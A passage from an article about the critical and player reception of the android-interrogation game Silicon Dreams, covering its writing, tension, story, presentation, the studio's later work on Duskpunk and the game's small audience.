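Critics agreed most in their praise for the writing. PC Gamer found every android more human than most characters in other games. Finger Guns noted that each subject speaks distinctively, and that androids with different emotional ranges respond differently. Gamereactor wrote that the interviews never dragged. Save or Quit praised the game for conveying so much of its plot through conversation without lecturing the player.

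Reviewers also liked how the dialogue reacts to the player. Indie Game Reviewer's critic often thought a case was settled until a single exchange proved the theory wrong, and found surprises even in the tutorial. Walker could not imagine how complex the code must be and called the game an "extraordinary narrative juggling act", despite the complaints about trust and Kronos's feedback.

Most critics also felt the game's moral pressure. PC Gamer's reviewer was full of dread when deciding other people's fates and worrying about the interrogator's own. Save or Quit's reviewer felt torn between treating the androids humanely and satisfying an unforgiving company.

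Reviewers disagreed about whether *Silicon Dreams* is tense enough. One reviewer on Backloggd compared it with *Papers, Please*, whose strict time limit forces players to make moral decisions before they have thought them through. *Silicon Dreams* usually lets players exhaust every topic first. The reviewer liked being able to learn more about each case but felt little tension. Indie Game Reviewer's critic made the same comparison but found that the branching stories and the wish to know more kept the game tense without a strict time limit.

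How much pressure players feel probably depends on what they fear. The clock in *Papers, Please* puts pressure on everyone, but the threat from Kronos works only on players who believe in it. One player quoted by the aggregator GameBrain did believe in it, and said the game sometimes perfectly captured the fear of a real performance review.

### Is the story predictable?

PC Gamer called the game "unpredictable for all the right reasons". Walker found no great surprises in the overall story, in which robots with feelings are complicated, they don't want to die, and humans disagree about them. In a feature later in 2021, TheGamer also thought the story covered little new ground, and Gamereactor called its main question familiar.

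These opinions are largely compatible because they concern different parts of the game. PC Gamer's examples of surprise come from individual interrogations, such as that of an android whom the reviewer decided to scrap, then to save, and finally to scrap. TheGamer's April review also praised the surprising responses. Walker found the revolt plot that connects the cases unsurprising, but enjoyed how far the game goes into details like the economic effects of androids and their built-in obsolescence.

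Reviewers and players differed on how predictable the story was. PC Gamer's reviewer warned that players would see one powerful sequence coming "a mile off". This is probably the scene in which the interrogator is questioned. A Backloggd player who called the story very predictable was still surprised by that scene. Another player, a self-described connoisseur of android stories, recognised many of the usual elements but thought it the best android story they had come across.

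The podcast Tales from the Backlog also found the larger story well-worn, but thought the viewpoint of a confined android worker made it fresh. Its host compared the interrogator's second-hand knowledge of the revolt to following the news, which many people find easy to ignore until it affects them.

This is a good explanation, though the earlier *Papers, Please* also keeps its inspector in a booth while a revolution develops elsewhere. But the revolt in *Silicon Dreams* is about the interrogator's own kind, so an interrogator who ignores the news is ignoring a dispute over whether Kronos may destroy androids like itself.

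### Too much *Blade Runner*

Critics' most specific complaint was about the game's references to its sources. PC Gamer's reviewer found the references to *Blade Runner* and Dick's novel cringeworthy, and Walker was relieved that nobody mentions Deckard. Still, PC Gamer's reviewer thought the game deserved to be mentioned alongside the film, and Walker thought it came about as close to a proper Voight-Kampff game as copyright allows.

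The studio could reasonably argue that the game's references to famous android stories helped people find it. The game's Steam page quotes Kotaku and TheGamer, both calling it a great *Blade Runner* game. Reviewers made similar references. DreadXP's review has "Like Tears In The Rain" in its title and ends with electric sheep, which also appear at the top of Save or Quit's review. Such references are useful to reviewers, who have to explain a game in a few words, but when a character makes one, it reminds the player that somebody wrote the dialogue.

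### Looks, sound and replaying

Finger Guns warned that the game isn't very interactive. It has only two places to look around, neither very detailed, and the player sees each from a fixed position. The reviewer also thought voice acting would have greatly improved the conversations. Gamereactor liked the music but wanted it to change during emotional scenes instead of looping, while DreadXP called the soundtrack amazing.

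Players often described the graphics as basic, and this sometimes weakened the drama. The studio had put a lot of effort into making players perform the decommissioning themselves. DreadXP's reviewer felt bad about shutting down ALEx, but a player quoted by GameBrain burst out laughing at the animation the first time they killed a robot.

One Backloggd reviewer thought that 3D graphics were too much for such a small team and that 2D would have left more time for other artwork. The reviewer also complained that questions appeared or disappeared for odd reasons and that the game sometimes lost track of what it had already logged. Such errors are especially harmful in a game about questioning witnesses, because players need to trust that a contradiction comes from the subject rather than a bug.

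Players also disagreed about how much thought the questions require. One Backloggd player had feared that interrogation would mean clicking through every line, but found that each question felt like a resource to use carefully. Another often clicked "mindlessly" and still reached a satisfactory conclusion, but conceded that aiming for a specific outcome might be difficult. It seems that careless players can usually reach some outcome, and that care matters more to those who want to save a particular android.

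Replaying the game to see its other outcomes is slow because nothing can be fast-forwarded. Gamereactor disliked having to sit through every interview again, and Save or Quit wanted the option to return to individual interrogations after finishing the game. Some players on GameBrain gave up on a second playthrough for this reason. PC Gamer found that the first ending can be abrupt, so these players may have been left with an unsatisfying story and little desire to look for a better one.

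### What the studio did next

Soon after release, Clockwork Bird was fixing bugs and adding features that players had asked for. Patton told Drake that he hoped to add a few more characters to interrogate. He and Adams had also wanted to sell packs with separate storylines set elsewhere in the same world, but sales were too weak to justify the time. Softpedia's reviewer also thought there was plenty of room to expand the story and mechanics in later games.

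The packs do not seem to have come out. In May 2026 the Steam page listed no add-ons and advertised no extra characters, although the studio could have added those in a free update. Patton was also interested in phone and Nintendo Switch versions, but the game is still available only on computers.

The studio cancelled its next project, an ambitious game in full 3D. In Miketendo64's *James Patton* (2024), Patton called it the hardest thing he had ever had to code, and believed he could have got it working with more time. The game sounds like the kind of oversized project he had warned beginners against.

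By December 2024 Patton was working alone, and Game Dev Days' *James Patton* also describes Clockwork Bird as a solo studio. He did not tell Miketendo64 when or why Adams had left. His other work includes *The Hidden Isle*, a tabletop role-playing game that uses tarot cards. He also did some of the writing for *Star Dynasties*, which he enjoyed because someone else was responsible for production.

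*Duskpunk*, the studio's next game, was due out on 19 November 2025. According to The Geekly Grind's *Spark revolution in antifascist steampunk RPG Duskpunk, coming to PC November 19th*, the player is a soldier whom the army has mistaken for dead and shipped home to be made into fuel. The soldier escapes and has to survive in the city while managing health, energy and stress. Like *Silicon Dreams*, the game is about someone whom the powerful treat as material, but this protagonist is human and can walk around. The 2D art imitates oil painting. Patton had told Miketendo64 that the lesson he most wished he had known earlier was to hire artists.

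The press release for *Duskpunk* promoted that game by citing the player rating of *Silicon Dreams* and PC Gamer's words "subtle and smart". In the original review, the sentence continues with a complaint about the *Blade Runner* references.

Patton told Miketendo64 that *Silicon Dreams* felt groundbreaking to work on and that people who have heard of him probably know him for it. He hoped that his later game, *Duskpunk*, would combine the critical success of *Silicon Dreams* with the financial success of *Spinnortality*.

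He did not talk about AI in that interview, even though chatbots had become widely used since the game came out. His clearest comments on the subject are in the interview with gamer_152, where he said worries about the "looming threat of automation" had heavily inspired Kronos. He was talking about companies replacing their workers, and did not predict that real machines would come to feel anything.

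### A small audience

Most players who review the game like it. Steam showed 218 user reviews in May 2026, only four more than in February, and rated them "Very Positive" overall. GameBrain counted 226 in June, 94% of them positive. On itch.io, the game has 4.6 out of 5 stars from 21 ratings. People who buy a text-heavy game about interrogating androids probably expect to enjoy it, so these ratings don't show how a wider audience would react.

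Silicon Dreams received a couple of hundred player reviews in five years, which is not many for a game that PC Gamer and Kotaku both recommended. Reviews are only a rough guide to sales, since most buyers never write one and some copies reach players through bundles. But TheGamer's remark that the game had come out to "relatively little fanfare" is still fair.

Scholars have paid it even less attention. There seem to be no academic studies of *Silicon Dreams*, although there are several of *Detroit: Become Human*. *Papers, Please* has also attracted scholars, including Morrissette, who argues in *Glory to Arstotzka* that it reproduces the monotony of bureaucratic work. Researchers could study whether the report forms in *Silicon Dreams* do the same, or whether the conversations are too interesting for the job to feel routine. The most likely reason for the lack of such a study is that few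 researchers have heard of the game.

The game's title also makes it hard to search for. For example, Burrow's *Silicon Dreams, Corporate Realities* (2026), an essay in the *Journal of Science Fiction*, is about how Silicon Valley uses science fiction to sell its vision of the future, and does not discuss the game.
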